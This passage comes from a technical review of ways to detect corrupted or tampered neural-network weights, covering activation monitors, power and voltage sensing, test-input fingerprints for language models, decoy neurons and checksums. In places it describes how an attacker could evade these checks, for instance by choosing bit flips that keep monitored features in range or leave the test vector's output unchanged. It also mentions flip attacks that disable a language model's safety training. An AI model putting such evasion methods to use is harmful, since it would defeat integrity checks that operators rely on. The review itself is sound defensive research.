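In tests, TERMon flagged 1.03% of clean inferences, which makes this probability 0.03%. With the harmful fault that it flagged least often, it flagged 66.5% of inferences, which makes the probability 74%. The table compares three rules at these two flag rates. Sateesan and Dushku calculated the figures for the strictest rule, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions.

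| Alarm rule | Average gap between false alarms | The same gap at 30 images per second | Chance of catching the fault within 12 inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 97 inferences | 3 seconds | almost 100% |
| Two of the last three | about 4,800 inferences | 2.7 minutes | over 99% |
| Four of the last six | about 9.2 million inferences | 3.5 days | 93.6% |

The gaps are probably too optimistic for a camera because successive video frames look alike, so one unusual scene could cause several flags in a row. Sateesan and Dushku say the choice of rule needs testing on clean inputs in their natural order.

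### Earlier monitors

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each neuron was on (output above zero) or off. Their monitor stores the on-off patterns that correctly classified training images produce. It warns if a new image's pattern differs from every stored one in more than a set number of neurons. For a traffic-sign network, they monitored 21 of the 84 neurons in one layer, chosen for their strong influence on the "stop sign" output.

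The monitor flagged 33% of the validation images when it required an exact match. Allowing three differences cut this to 4.6%. The network had misclassified 55% of the images that were still flagged, compared with 3.3% overall.

Cheng and colleagues aimed to find inputs unlike the training data and did not test faults. On-off patterns also discard the most obvious sign of a corrupted floating-point weight, a huge activation, because 10³⁰ and 1 both count as "on".

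Köylü and colleagues at Delft University of Technology built a detector that summarizes each layer by its activation rate, the share of its neurons that are active. If 100,000 of the 290,400 outputs of AlexNet's first layer are above zero, the rate is 0.344. The detector flags an inference if any monitored layer's rate is too far from its average on clean images, for example by more than three standard deviations. Extracting the rates added less than 2% to inference time.

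The reported coverage is typically above 96%, but this figure counts a missed fault as covered if it was harmless. With one random fault per trial in AlexNet, the prediction changed in only 1.7% of trials, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 98.3%. The paper's detector scored 99.2%, so it caught about half of the harmful faults. Across three image classifiers, with one, five or ten faults per trial, the same calculation gives detection rates of 53–94% for harmful faults. The false alarm rates were 1.6–3.8%. Faults in the last layers were harder to detect because the errors had fewer layers to spread through.

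Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, looked for the smallest set of measurements that still worked. They add up the outputs of each filter in a convolutional layer, sort the sums and read off eleven markers: the smallest, the largest and nine evenly spaced ones in between. A memory fault typically makes a few activations enormous and moves only the top marker. A noisy or blurred image shifts many activations slightly and moves the lower markers too. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the markers, separates the two cases.

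For the object detector YOLO, the full monitor uses 825 values, which cover all the markers in all 75 convolutional layers. Two or three values from two layers were enough to keep at least 95% of its performance, though one of those layers usually had to be near the end of the network.

The best detection rates for harmful errors were around 98%, and about 96% of the alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms would be much lower in real use, because faulty samples outnumbered clean ones by about two to one in the tests. Geissler and colleagues also added extra flips in the three highest exponent bits of 32-bit numbers, where errors are largest and easiest to detect. The reduced monitor added 0.3–1.6% to the inference time of the object detectors, but 10.7% for the image classifier ResNet50 and 53.8% for AlexNet, which do less computation per image.

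### TERMon's eight features

TERMon uses fewer measurements than most of its predecessors and checks them in a dedicated circuit. It watches eight features:

| Where | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Input image | average value; standard deviation |
| First convolutional layer | average activation; share of zeros |
| First fully connected layer | largest activation |
| Output | highest class probability; its lead over the second highest; entropy, or how evenly the probabilities are spread |

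Each class has its own ranges, and the monitor applies those of the class the network has just predicted. If the network classifies an image as a ship, all eight values must lie within the ranges learned from clean images that it also classified as ships. The monitor therefore raises a flag if a value is outside its range for ships, even if that value is common overall.

The circuit checks the ranges by matching bits. For each feature, Sateesan and Dushku sort the limits of all the classes into one list of thresholds. The circuit writes a 1 for every threshold that the measured value exceeds and a 0 for the rest. For example, if one feature has a range of 2 to 5 for class A and 4 to 9 for class B, the thresholds are 2, 4, 5 and 9, and a value of 7 becomes 1110. A value in A's range exceeds 2, may exceed 4, and does not exceed 5 or 9, so the pattern for A is 1?00, where the question mark matches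 either bit. The pattern for B is 11?0. The code 1110 fits B's pattern but not A's, so the monitor flags the inference if the network predicted A.

With ten classes and eight features, the code has 8 × 20 = 160 bits. The circuit compares it with all ten patterns at once and gives a result within two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at the prototype's top speed. In every test, the result matched an ordinary range check's. The thresholds must be exactly at the limits of the ranges. With evenly spaced thresholds, the detection rate for one harmful corruption fell from 66.6% to 2.0%.

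The two cycles do not include measuring the features, which the prototype does in software on the device's main processor. Sateesan and Dushku leave measuring the complete system to future work.

### Detection rises with the harm

Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon on a small image classifier with about 600,000 weights and an accuracy of 84.0% on CIFAR-10. They made three sequences of random bit flips in the weights and tested the network after 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 flips. This gave 18 corrupted models with 32-bit floating-point weights:

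| Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Corrupted models | Inferences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 8 | 1.0–1.1% |
| 49.6 | 3 | about 67% |
| 61.8 | 1 | 81% |
| 72.7–73.7 | 6 | 100% |

TERMon's flag rate followed the damage much more closely than the number of flips. Ten flips ruined one model, while 200 flips left another unharmed, and TERMon flagged that model no more often than an uncorrupted network. This is probably because harmful flips in floating-point weights produce huge activations, which both make the output wrong and fall outside the normal range. This behaviour suits a satellite or a remote sensor, where reloading the model after every harmless flip would take a lot of resources.

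No model lost between 0.2 and 49.6 points, so the tests don't show how often TERMon would flag a fault that causes a 5-point loss or ruins a single class. The 18 models also share flips, because each sequence keeps its earlier ones, and the same flip may well have caused the loss in all three models that lost 49.6 points.

Results for other number formats add little. With 8-bit floating-point weights, TERMon flagged every inference of the five harmful models, but in all five a flip had turned a weight into a "not a number" code, which a much simpler test would find. With 8-bit and 4-bit integers, even 500 random flips barely changed the accuracy, so there was almost nothing harmful to detect. Flips chosen by an attacker can do far more damage. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that cut the accuracy of an image classifier with integer weights from 69.8%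 to 0.1% with 13 chosen flips.

Sateesan and Dushku assume that nobody tampers with the measured features, disables the monitoring circuit or chooses weight changes that keep the features within range. They tested only random weight faults and left targeted ones to future work, so TERMon's detection rates apply to failing hardware. An attacker with a copy of the network and its ranges could try out bit flips on that copy and use only a harmful one that stays within range.

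### Measuring power and voltage

A monitor can also detect corrupted weights without access to the activations, by measuring the chip's power draw. Different numbers make the chip's transistors switch differently, so a corrupted weight slightly changes how much power the chip draws.

In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak (2025) measured the power use of a microcontroller, a very small computer used in sensors and wearables. Before deployment, they ran the unaltered model 500 times on one fixed test input. They filtered out most of the noise, chose one recording as a template and calculated how strongly each of the other recordings correlated with it. To check the device later, they ran the same input a few more times and used the Mann–Whitney U test to judge whether the new correlations differed systematically from the old ones.

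With five runs per check, the method detected all 1,200 altered models, 400 of which had only four changed weights in the last layer. It raised no alarm in 400 trials with unaltered models. With three runs, it caught 9–27% of the bit-flip attacks and raised false alarms on 26–77% of the unaltered models. These false alarms are troubling because Paul and Zuzak set the alarm threshold at a probability of 10⁻⁵, which should make false alarms extremely rare for any number of runs if the test's assumptions hold. The perfect score with five runs may therefore depend on conditions in their laboratory.

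The method needs a new template for each device and cannot distinguish a changed weight from a failing component or a change in temperature. It also assumes that the chip runs one program at a time, which rules out most shared servers. Like other checks that use a fixed test input, it misses transient faults that occur during normal use.

Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori (2026) measure voltage during normal inferences, so they don't need a test input (*Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring*). They used FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture, and placed voltage sensors next to the network's circuits. The networks were binary, with every weight either +1 or −1, so a bit flip reverses a weight's sign. The detector splits each voltage recording into short windows, compares each window with a learned threshold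 and adds up the weighted results.

The result from a single inference can be unreliable. In one example, the detector flags 95% of faulty inferences but also 36% of clean ones. Raising an alarm only when it flags at least nine of eleven inferences brings the false alarm rate below 1%. If the flags are independent, this rule still detects about 98% of faults.

Combining inferences in this way let Meyers and colleagues detect over 99% of weight faults without false alarms in nearly all their tests. Detection took 0.1 to 1.4 seconds at 30 images per second. The exception was a traffic-sign network with 1% of its weights flipped, where the faults took too long to detect but reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The researchers trained the detector only on weight faults, but it also found neurons whose outputs were stuck at 0 or 1.

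Even the smallest faults tested were large, affecting 1% of the weights, or about 3,300 flips in the simplest network, which recognizes handwritten digits. The results give little reason to expect the sensors to detect an attack that needs only a few flips.

### Harmful faults that look normal

All these monitors can miss a harmful change that leaves every monitored value within its normal range. If an image classifier gives "stop" a score of 4.1 and "yield" a score of 3.9, an error of 0.3 is enough to change the answer while both scores remain ordinary.

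Range checks are most likely to miss faults in integer weights, because a single flip can change such a weight only by a limited amount. One early monitor recorded the lowest and highest output of each layer on clean inputs, multiplied both by 1.1 and raised an alarm if a value fell outside these limits. Li and colleagues examined how this monitor would perform on an 8-bit classifier. Whenever a fault had changed the prediction, the largest activation was still within the normal limit, so the monitor would have missed all of these faults.

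Floating-point networks have the same problem, but an average can hide it. In *DOC*, Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025) injected 4,160 faults into random weight bits of ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 32-bit weights. They added up the outputs of each convolutional layer and flagged sums more than six standard deviations above the average. This caught 98.5% of the wrong predictions but only 17% of the faults that could cause a wrong prediction.

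Both figures are correct because a small share of the harmful faults caused most of the wrong predictions. Flips in the top exponent bit caused many wrong predictions and were easy to detect. The other 83% of the harmful faults caused only 1.5% of the wrong predictions and left the layer sums looking normal. For random faults, 98.5% is the more useful figure, but an attacker who wants to change the answer for a few particular images needs only one of the faults that the monitor misses.

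Turco and colleagues therefore added a second step. When the network's two highest scores are close together, which happened on about 5.5% of inferences, the system runs a set of test images with known correct answers. Five test images raised the share of harmful faults detected to 87%, and 21 raised it to 92.5%. They estimate that each image adds about 5.5% to the average computation, so using five adds 28% and using 21 more than doubles it.

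### More features, random features and longer windows

One remedy is to monitor more features. Rahaman and colleagues collect many statistics from every layer, including the share of zeros, the entropy and how heavily the activations cluster at extreme values, and a small trained classifier uses them to decide whether the network is corrupted. They report a detection accuracy of up to 98% for vision models and 74–95% for language models under random, targeted and adaptive attacks. The monitor adds about 10% to the inference time, or about 6% in a setting with less overhead. Accuracy counts both missed faults and false alarms as errors, so these figures are not comparable with TERMon's detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. These are the broadest tests of the idea so far, but the lower results for language models suggest that more statistics do not solve the problem there.

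The choice of features seems to matter more than their number, and using more features can even make detection worse. Sateesan and Dushku compared TERMon with a detector that combines all the features into one measure of distance from normal. With the eight features, this detector flagged 66.4% of inferences under a severe weight fault. With 128 averages from the last convolutional layer instead, it flagged 1.3%, hardly more than the false alarm rate. The averages replaced a few informative values with many that the fault barely changed.

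Another remedy is to make the choice unpredictable. Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024) developed this idea in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* to detect adversarial inputs, which are images altered very slightly to make an intact network give a wrong answer. They note that an attacker with a copy of a fixed detector can test inputs against it in private. Even if the detector catches 99.9% of them, a few thousand attempts should yield several that pass, and the attacker sends only those.

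Fisher and colleagues build a large bank of detectors and draw a few at random for each input. Each detector averages the activations of 50 randomly chosen neurons from the last layers. They call such a subset a neural fingerprint, though it is unrelated to recorded responses to test inputs. They keep a subset if its average differs clearly between clean and attacked images of a class. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best 20 of 100,000 subsets together detected 94–99% of the attacks on two image classifiers. This result does not show how well a random draw would perform. They also did not test an attacker who adapts to the whole bank.

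The argument about private testing also applies to weight faults, because an attacker can test bit flips on a copy of a fixed range monitor as easily as altered images. Random draws should help even more here, because an adversarial input is checked with one draw, while a corrupted weight is checked with a new draw on every inference. A fault that escapes 90% of draws has a 0.5% chance of escaping 50 in a row. But 50 clean inferences also give 50 chances for a false alarm, so the monitor would still have to wait for several flags before reporting a fault.

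The reasons for expecting random subsets of neurons to work apply less well to corrupted weights than to adversarial inputs. Fisher and colleagues argue that an adversarial input mainly changes the neurons that decide the answer, while many others still carry information about the true class. A corrupted weight doesn't follow this pattern. If it disturbs one neuron, the average over 50 neurons shifts by only a fiftieth of the error, which is easy to detect when the error is huge but hard when it is moderate. If every activation stays within its normal range, choosing a random subset doesn't help.

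Longer windows have the best experimental support, since Meyers and colleagues used them to turn a weak signal into reliable detection. They work only if the fault raises the flag rate. A monitor needs about 3,000 inferences, or 100 seconds of video at 30 images per second, to tell a flag rate of 2% from a normal rate of 1% with 95% detection and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

Over such periods, changes in the input can cause false alarms. TERMon flagged 15% of images with heavy artificial fog and 76% of those with severely altered contrast, although the weights were intact. A long window would therefore raise an alarm in bad weather. The operator would then need another check, such as a test input or a checksum, to find out whether the weights had changed.

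## Test inputs and added neurons as fingerprints

Fog and a corrupted weight can both push a network's activity out of its normal range. A fixed test input helps tell them apart. Before deployment, engineers run a chosen input through the clean network and store the response. They rerun the same input from time to time while the network is in use. Since the input hasn't changed, a different response points to changed weights or a fault in the computation. The stored responses to one or more such inputs form the model's fingerprint.

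Anyone who can send a model an input and read its output can run a fingerprint test, without access to the weights or a second copy of them. Customers can therefore use the test to check a model on someone else's servers.

### What to compare

Suppose a classifier gives a test image a score of 4.1 for "stop" and 2.0 for "yield", and a flipped bit lowers the first score to 3.7. The predicted class is still "stop", so a test must compare the scores, not just the class, to detect the error.

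The difference is large in practice. Besides their activation-rate monitor, Köylü and colleagues tested a detector that stores all 1,000 output probabilities for one reference image, which takes 4 KB. The table shows their results from injecting one random fault at a time. The last column approximates what a comparison of predicted classes would have caught.

| Network | Faults that changed any output | Faults that made the prediction wrong |
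|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 66% | 2.8% |
| VGG | 64.3% | 2.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 83.5% | 3.4% |

With five faults at once, the detector flagged at least 98.6% of cases. It raised no false alarms.

Köylü and colleagues also report that the detector caught 99.9–100% of the harmful faults, but each image in the test appears to have served as its own reference. That would make high coverage unsurprising, because a fault that changes an image's predicted class must also change that image's outputs. In real use, the reference image is fixed and users send other images. The detector could then miss a harmful fault, because a corrupted weight may have an input of zero on the reference image but a nonzero input on a user's image.

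Comparing activations inside the network can reveal errors that later layers would erase, but comparing only an early layer's activations misses every fault in the layers after it. The final values used to compute the network's answer are a good compromise, since any weight fault that changes the answer must also change them.

The test is an inference, so running it after every real one adds 99–100% to the time. Köylü and colleagues suggest running it only when the activation monitor raises a flag. In the fog example, the network would then give the correct outputs for the reference image, and the system would drop the alarm.

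It would also drop correct alarms about transient faults, because the error is gone by the time the test runs. If such a fault strikes during the test itself, the alarm is correct, but repeating the test gives the normal response.

### Choosing inputs that react to small changes

When a host returns only the predicted class, the best test inputs are close to a decision boundary, where two classes have nearly equal scores and a small change in the weights can change the prediction. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proposes keeping a secret set of such inputs, called markers. One of its methods slightly alters all the weights at random and keeps the inputs whose class changes most easily. Another alters ordinary images until they lie near a boundary.

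If tampering changes each marker's class with probability p, independently of the others, a set of s markers reveals it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^s

For 99% detection, this requires 7 markers if p is 0.5 and 459 if p is 0.01. Le Merrer and Trédan round these down to 6 and 458. Independence is a doubtful assumption for a single flipped bit, because if the corrupted weight barely affects any of the boundaries near the markers, adding more markers of the same kind won't help much. The attacks Le Merrer and Trédan tested, such as compressing or retraining the model, typically change many weights.

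Meng, Hosseini and Yang (2021), in *A Self-Test Framework for Detecting Fault-induced Accuracy Drop in Neural Network Accelerators*, selected ordinary test images by simulating many faulty versions of a network and counting how often each image's predicted class changed. They kept the images whose class changed often under all three simulated fault types: random bit flips, flips of the top bit, and gradual drift in the stored values. They recommend a set of 15 images. For one of their two classifiers, enlarging the set from 5 to 20 images cut the share of faulty networks that passed the test from 5% to 2%.

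The lowest fault rate in these tests was 0.01%. In a network with a million 8-bit weights, a random fault rate of 0.01% per bit means about 800 flipped bits, so the results are weak evidence about a single flip. At 0.01%, the loss of accuracy was negligible, and the test was already less reliable than at higher rates.

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, calculated which inputs would be most sensitive. If the weights change slightly, output yᵢ changes by approximately the sum of (∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ)·Δwⱼ over all weights, where ∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ is the rate at which the output responds to weight wⱼ. The defender doesn't know in advance which weights will change, so the method looks for an input v that makes all these rates large:

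S(v) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ)²

For a single neuron without its nonlinear function, each rate is the input that the weight multiplies. With the inputs 2, 1 and 0.5 from the earlier example, S is 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25. A weight whose input is zero adds nothing to S, and the test can't detect a change in that weight.

The method starts from a natural image and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase S. It stops before the image looks unusual, because a dishonest host that recognized the test images could answer them with an intact copy of the model.

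A single image leaves many neurons inactive, so it can't reveal changes to the weights applied to their outputs. He et al. therefore generate many candidate images and add them to the fingerprint one at a time, always choosing the one that activates the most neurons not activated by the images already chosen.

With fewer than ten such images, He and colleagues detected over 99% of the changes they tested, even when they could see only the predicted class. Fewer than three images were enough when the host returned more than the top class. The changes included hidden triggers, retraining on malicious data and compression. They calculated S using only the last layer's weights, because every attack known to them altered that layer. These detection rates may not apply to random bit flips, which can occur in any layer.

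### LM-Fix, a test prompt for language models

Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, applied the idea to language models and tested it on single bit flips. The check works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the operator feeds the clean model a fixed test prompt, called the test vector, and has the model generate one token.
2. The software captures the output of the model's last layer just before the model picks that token and stores it as the reference value. The choice of token may involve chance, but the values before it don't.
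3. In use, the model answers a user's prompt and the software holds the answer back.
4. The software runs the test vector again and compares the new values with the reference.
5. If they are identical, the user receives the answer. Otherwise the software repairs the model and answers the prompt again.

The test is much faster than producing a long answer because the model processes all the test vector's tokens in one pass, whereas it generates an answer one token at a time.

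Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model. The overhead figures are for a test after every prompt, with answers of up to 200 tokens.

| Model | Number format | Single flips detected, 200-token test | Overhead | Single flips detected, 1,000-token test | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | float32 | 96.6% | 7.7% | 98.9% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | float16 | 95.1% | 2.3% | 98.8% | 9.0% |
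| Llama 3.2 3B | 8-bit float | 97.1% | 2.2% | 99.2% | 8.9% |
| Phi 4 mini 3.5B | INT8 | 99.8% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 2 7B | bfloat16 | 91.4% | 3.4% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 2 7B | float32 | 93.7% | 4.7% | 98.0% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | bfloat16 | 93.6% | 4.0% | 98.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | float16 | 93.3% | 2.4% | 98.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | float16 | 91.1% | 1.0% | 97.7% | 3.5% |
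| QwQ 30B | 8-bit float | 95.7% | 2.8% | 97.5% | 9.2% |

The paper's headline rate of more than 94% at 200 tokens is an average (94.7%), and five of the ten models are below 94%. These rates count all faults, including harmless ones, which makes them high compared with those of most activation monitors.

LM-Fix detected more flips when the test was longer. In the 8-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B, it detected 8% of flips with a single token, 68% with ten tokens and 94% with 100. A longer prompt gives each weight more inputs to multiply, so at least one of them is more likely to carry the error to the output.

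The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits of the weights and did not meaningfully change perplexity. When several bits flipped at once, the detection rate was close to 100%, as expected, because one detectable flip is enough to trigger the alarm.

Tahmasivand and colleagues call their overhead figures a worst case because they ran the test after every prompt. But shorter answers would make the overhead higher. If answers took a tenth as long to generate, it would be roughly 20% instead of 2.2% for the 8-bit Llama. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest testing every few minutes rather than after every prompt, because they say Rowhammer attacks take a long time to prepare. Users could then receive wrong answers until the next test.

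LM-Fix also detected every instance of two published attacks that disable a language model's safety training with 5 to 25 flipped bits. Neither attack was designed to avoid the check. An attacker who knew the test vector could look for flips that leave the model's output on it exactly the same while changing the answers to other prompts. This would be easier in a mixture-of-experts model, because the test covers only the experts that its tokens activate. The ten models in the study each use all their main weight matrices for every token.

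### When rounding changes the response

LM-Fix requires an exact match, which is harder to guarantee on a busy server than in a laboratory. Rounding depends on the order of the additions, and a GPU may change that order based on how many requests it is processing together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large language model gave 80 different answers when sent the same prompt 1,000 times, even though it always picked the most likely token.

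The LM-Fix paper also suggests saving time by running the test vector alongside users' prompts. Unless the software fixes the order of the additions, a change in the number of prompts could then alter the output slightly and trigger a false alarm. The operator can run the test separately under fixed conditions, or accept small differences and miss the faults that cause them. The stored reference takes up less than 1 KB, too little for the tens of thousands of scores that a language model typically produces for one token. LM-Fix may therefore store a hash or only some of the values, and a hash would make it impossible to allow for small differences.

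### Repairing the weights

LM-Fix uses the same test vector to locate the damage. It first clears the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data in use, and repeats the test. If the values now match, the weights in main memory were intact and the repair is finished. If not, LM-Fix compares each layer's output with a stored one to find the corrupted layer.

Within that layer, mismatched outputs show which rows of the weight table contain errors. Running the test again with the table rotated 90 degrees shows which columns contain errors, and the corrupted weights lie where those rows and columns cross.

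The software then solves equations for the original weights. Suppose a row has one corrupted weight w, which the test input multiplies by 3. If the stored output is 25 and the intact weights contribute 10, then 3w = 15 and w = 5. A row with several corrupted weights requires several test inputs. LM-Fix treats the bits of each weight as an integer, so the result is exact even for floating-point weights.

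This can restore up to 50 weights per layer. The stored data takes up 1.9–5% of the model's memory, and the repair is over 100 times faster than reloading the model. If the fault keeps coming back, the system alerts an administrator. *BitFlipScope* (2025) also aims to locate and repair bit flips in language models, including when no clean copy is available for comparison.

### Checking real answers on a second machine

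Other fingerprints let users check whether a provider is running the promised language model. They consist of activations recorded during ordinary answers, so they don't need a fixed test input. A verifier later runs the same prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations.

*TOPLOC* (2025) encodes the largest activations and their positions in a compact form. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it uses 128 values from the last hidden layer. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the list of activations a by a random matrix P with only a few rows, which both sides generate from a shared seed. The provider sends the short list Pa. The verifier computes Pâ from its own activations â and measures the distance between the two:

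d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

A random projection of this kind approximately preserves distances, so two very different sets of activations usually stay far apart. To set the alarm threshold, the verifier runs the correct model on several kinds of GPU and measures how much d varies.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method by secretly reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4. Two output tokens were enough to distinguish the degraded model from the correct one almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect). Comparing only the tokens, with the random choices synchronized between the two machines, required up to 300 tokens, because a degraded model still picks the same token most of the time. Internal values are more informative than final answers in language models too.

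Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. When the provider stored the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits, detection took 16–20 tokens for one of the models. In the hardest setting, Activation-DiFR sent 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to reach the same accuracy.

The second run of the model accounts for most of the overhead. The verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, often at three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. Checking every answer might therefore take roughly a fifth to a third of the original computing time. Checking a random sample is enough to detect persistent faults that affect many answers.

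Because the method examines real answers, it can also catch a transient fault if the verifier checks the affected answer. But Karvonen and colleagues did not test bit flips. A flip changes only one weight, whereas reducing the precision changes nearly all of them. A flip would go undetected if its effect were smaller than the normal differences between GPUs.

Activation fingerprints also don't check the step that picks the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's inference service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, which went undetected for weeks. An activation check would probably have missed it, since the activations for the resulting text could still be correct.

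### Adding copies of neurons

The checks so far leave the network as it is. Another approach adds neurons whose only purpose is to reveal a fault. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Fault Injection Detection for FPGA-based DNN Execution Using Siamese Path Verification*, give selected neurons a twin with the same inputs and a copy of the same weights. If y is the original neuron's value and ỹ the twin's, then without a fault

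y = ỹ

Two more neurons in the next layer compute ỹ − y and y − ỹ. The network replaces negative values with zero, so a single difference neuron would miss half of the errors. With two neurons, one is always positive when y and ỹ differ. Connections with a weight of 1 carry this signal through the remaining layers to the output, where any value above zero means a fault.

In the earlier example, the correct value is 0.60. After a bit flip, the original neuron's sum is −0.68, which the nonlinear function turns into 0. The twin still produces 0.60, so the two difference neurons give 0.60 and 0. All connections from the added neurons to the original ones have zero weight, so the network's normal answers stay the same and it needs no retraining.

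This rechecks the same neurons on every inference, using ordinary network operations. It can catch transient faults as well as persistent ones. However, it misses an error if both sums are negative, because both neurons then output zero. It also misses any fault in an earlier layer that has no twins, because the twin receives the same wrong inputs as the original.

Feng and colleagues assume that attackers target the weights with the largest absolute values, so they protect the neurons with the most such weights. They tested the method on a small network for handwritten digits, with layers of 200, 50 and 10 neurons. Without protection, changing 7% of the weights could reduce accuracy below 50%. The best version protected 20% of the weights in the first two layers and 60% in the last, and ran more than 60% faster than a scheme with a complete second model.

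Feng and colleagues report the protected network's accuracy under attack instead of a detection rate. This is odd, because the added neurons can detect a fault but not correct it. A fault in an unprotected weight goes unnoticed unless it disturbs a neuron and its twin differently. Choosing new neurons at random each time the operator uploads the model would cover more weights over time. Feng and colleagues propose this but do not test it.

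### Planting decoys for attackers

In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) try to control where an attacker flips bits. They make a few neurons, called honey neurons, unusually attractive targets and check only the weights leading out of them.

The simplest version multiplies a honey neuron's output o by a factor γ, such as 2, and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor. The contribution to the next layer stays the same, apart from rounding:

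(w/γ) × (γo) = wo

For example, an output of 2 and a weight of 0.25 become 4 and 0.125, and the product is still 0.50. But if the weight's top bit flips, changing the weight by 0.64 in INT8, the next neuron's sum now changes by 2.56 instead of 1.28. Attack programs that look for the most damaging bits typically rank them by how strongly each affects the network's error. That effect grows with the neuron's output, so these programs tend to select these weights.

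To check the weights, the system feeds the layer an artificial input with 1 for the honey neuron and 0 for all others. The layer's ordinary multiplications and additions then give the sums of the honey weights, which the system compares with stored sums. If a sum doesn't match, the system restores the weights from a protected copy.

Liu and colleagues tested three known attacks and four variants designed to avoid the decoys, each on six networks with 8-bit weights. The system detected every attack. Each attack flipped several bits, and the system only had to catch one. It added 1.1–9.7% to the inference time, and planting the decoys without retraining lowered accuracy by 0.1–1.9 percentage points. The decoys also make the network more fragile. In the small classifier ResNet-20, one attack needed an average of 16 flips without decoys and 5 with them, so an attack caught late could do more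 damage than it would without decoys.

The study includes a rare measurement of random neuron monitoring. On ResNet-20, a random check had to cover at least half of the neurons to detect over 90% of attacks, and checking that many added 1.82 milliseconds to a 1.13-millisecond inference. Checking the honey neurons, 2.8% of the total, took 0.11 milliseconds and detected every attack.

That comparison counts only one check per attack. If an attack corrupts four neurons, a random half of the neurons includes at least one of them 94% of the time, which fits the measured rate. A random sample of 2.8% would include a corrupted neuron 11% of the time, so checking a new sample at each inference would find the attack after about nine inferences on average. Decoys still work better against these attackers, but by a smaller margin.

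The defence assumes that attackers search for the most damaging bits and don't know where the decoys are. They may know everything else about the network, including its weights, but they must not be able to alter the checker or the protected copy. One of the four attack variants avoided the most sensitive weights, and another avoided the most active neurons. A third attacked only the most active neurons, on the assumption that the defender had hidden the decoys among less active ones. The fourth avoided neurons where trial runs had flipped bits. All four still hit at least one decoy in every test.

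An attacker who knows the exact positions of the decoys can avoid them. To counter this, Liu and colleagues made some other neurons less sensitive and added more decoys. An informed attacker then had to flip up to 243 bits in ResNet-20 instead of 14. This makes the attack harder, but the checker still doesn't detect it if it succeeds.

Random hardware faults are no more likely to hit a decoy than any other weight. In the larger classifier, ResNet-34, the honey weights make up about 0.5% of all weights, so a single random flip would miss them and go undetected about 99.5% of the time.

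## Checksums and hashes of the stored weights

A signature is a checksum or hash of the stored weights. It can cover all of them, while decoys cover a small share. Checking the signature doesn't require a test input or a full trusted copy of the weights, and it can detect a corrupted weight even when that weight's current input is zero.

### How a signature works

A signature scheme has three steps:

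1. Before deployment, engineers divide the weights into groups, such as layers, and compute a signature for each group from a trusted copy.
2. They store these reference values in protected memory. Designers often choose the small memory on the processor chip itself, because Rowhammer acts on the separate memory chips that hold the weights.
3. In use, the checker reads the weights again, recomputes the signatures and compares them with the stored ones.

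If the checker compares the weights' signature with the stored reference whenever the processor fetches weights for an inference, it can stop that inference before the network gives a wrong answer. Intact weights always give the same signature, so false alarms occur only if the check itself or the stored reference is faulty.

The simplest signature is a sum. The neuron from the earlier example has weights of 0.25, −0.10 and 0.40, which INT8 stores as 50, −20 and 80 with a scale of 0.005. Their sum is 110. A flip in the top bit subtracts 128 from a positive integer and adds 128 to a negative one, so two such flips can cancel:

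| What happens | Stored integers | Checksum | Neuron's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 50, −20, 80 | 110 | 0.60 |
| Top bit of the first weight flips | −78, −20, 80 | −18 | −0.68 |
| Top bits of the first two weights flip | −78, 108, 80 | 110 | −0.04 |

The checksum catches the single flip but misses the double one, although the neuron's result is badly wrong in both cases.

A good hash mixes its input so thoroughly that any change gives a practically random new value. An ideal hash of b bits has 2^b equally likely values, so a random change to the weights escapes with probability

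P(miss) = 2^(−b)

This is 1 in 256 for 8 bits, 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

Repeating random neuron checks improves the odds of detecting a fault, but repeating a hash check does not, because the same corrupted weights always give the same hash. If the hash check misses a fault once, it will miss it every time unless the operator changes the hash function and computes new reference values from clean weights.

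### Protection against accidents and against attackers

Signatures that work equally well against random errors can differ greatly against an attacker:

| Type | Random errors | Deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum checksum | Catches any single changed weight if it keeps enough bits of the sum, but misses changes that cancel | An attacker can choose changes that cancel |
| Cyclic redundancy check (CRC) | Catches every error of up to a set number of flipped bits in a block of limited length | The formula is public, so an attacker can calculate which changes escape |
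| Fast hash, such as Pearson or xxHash | Misses about 2^(−b) of random changes | Not designed to stop anyone from searching for changes that escape |
| Cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256 | Misses practically nothing | No one knows a feasible way to find other weights with the same hash, but the stored hash needs protection |
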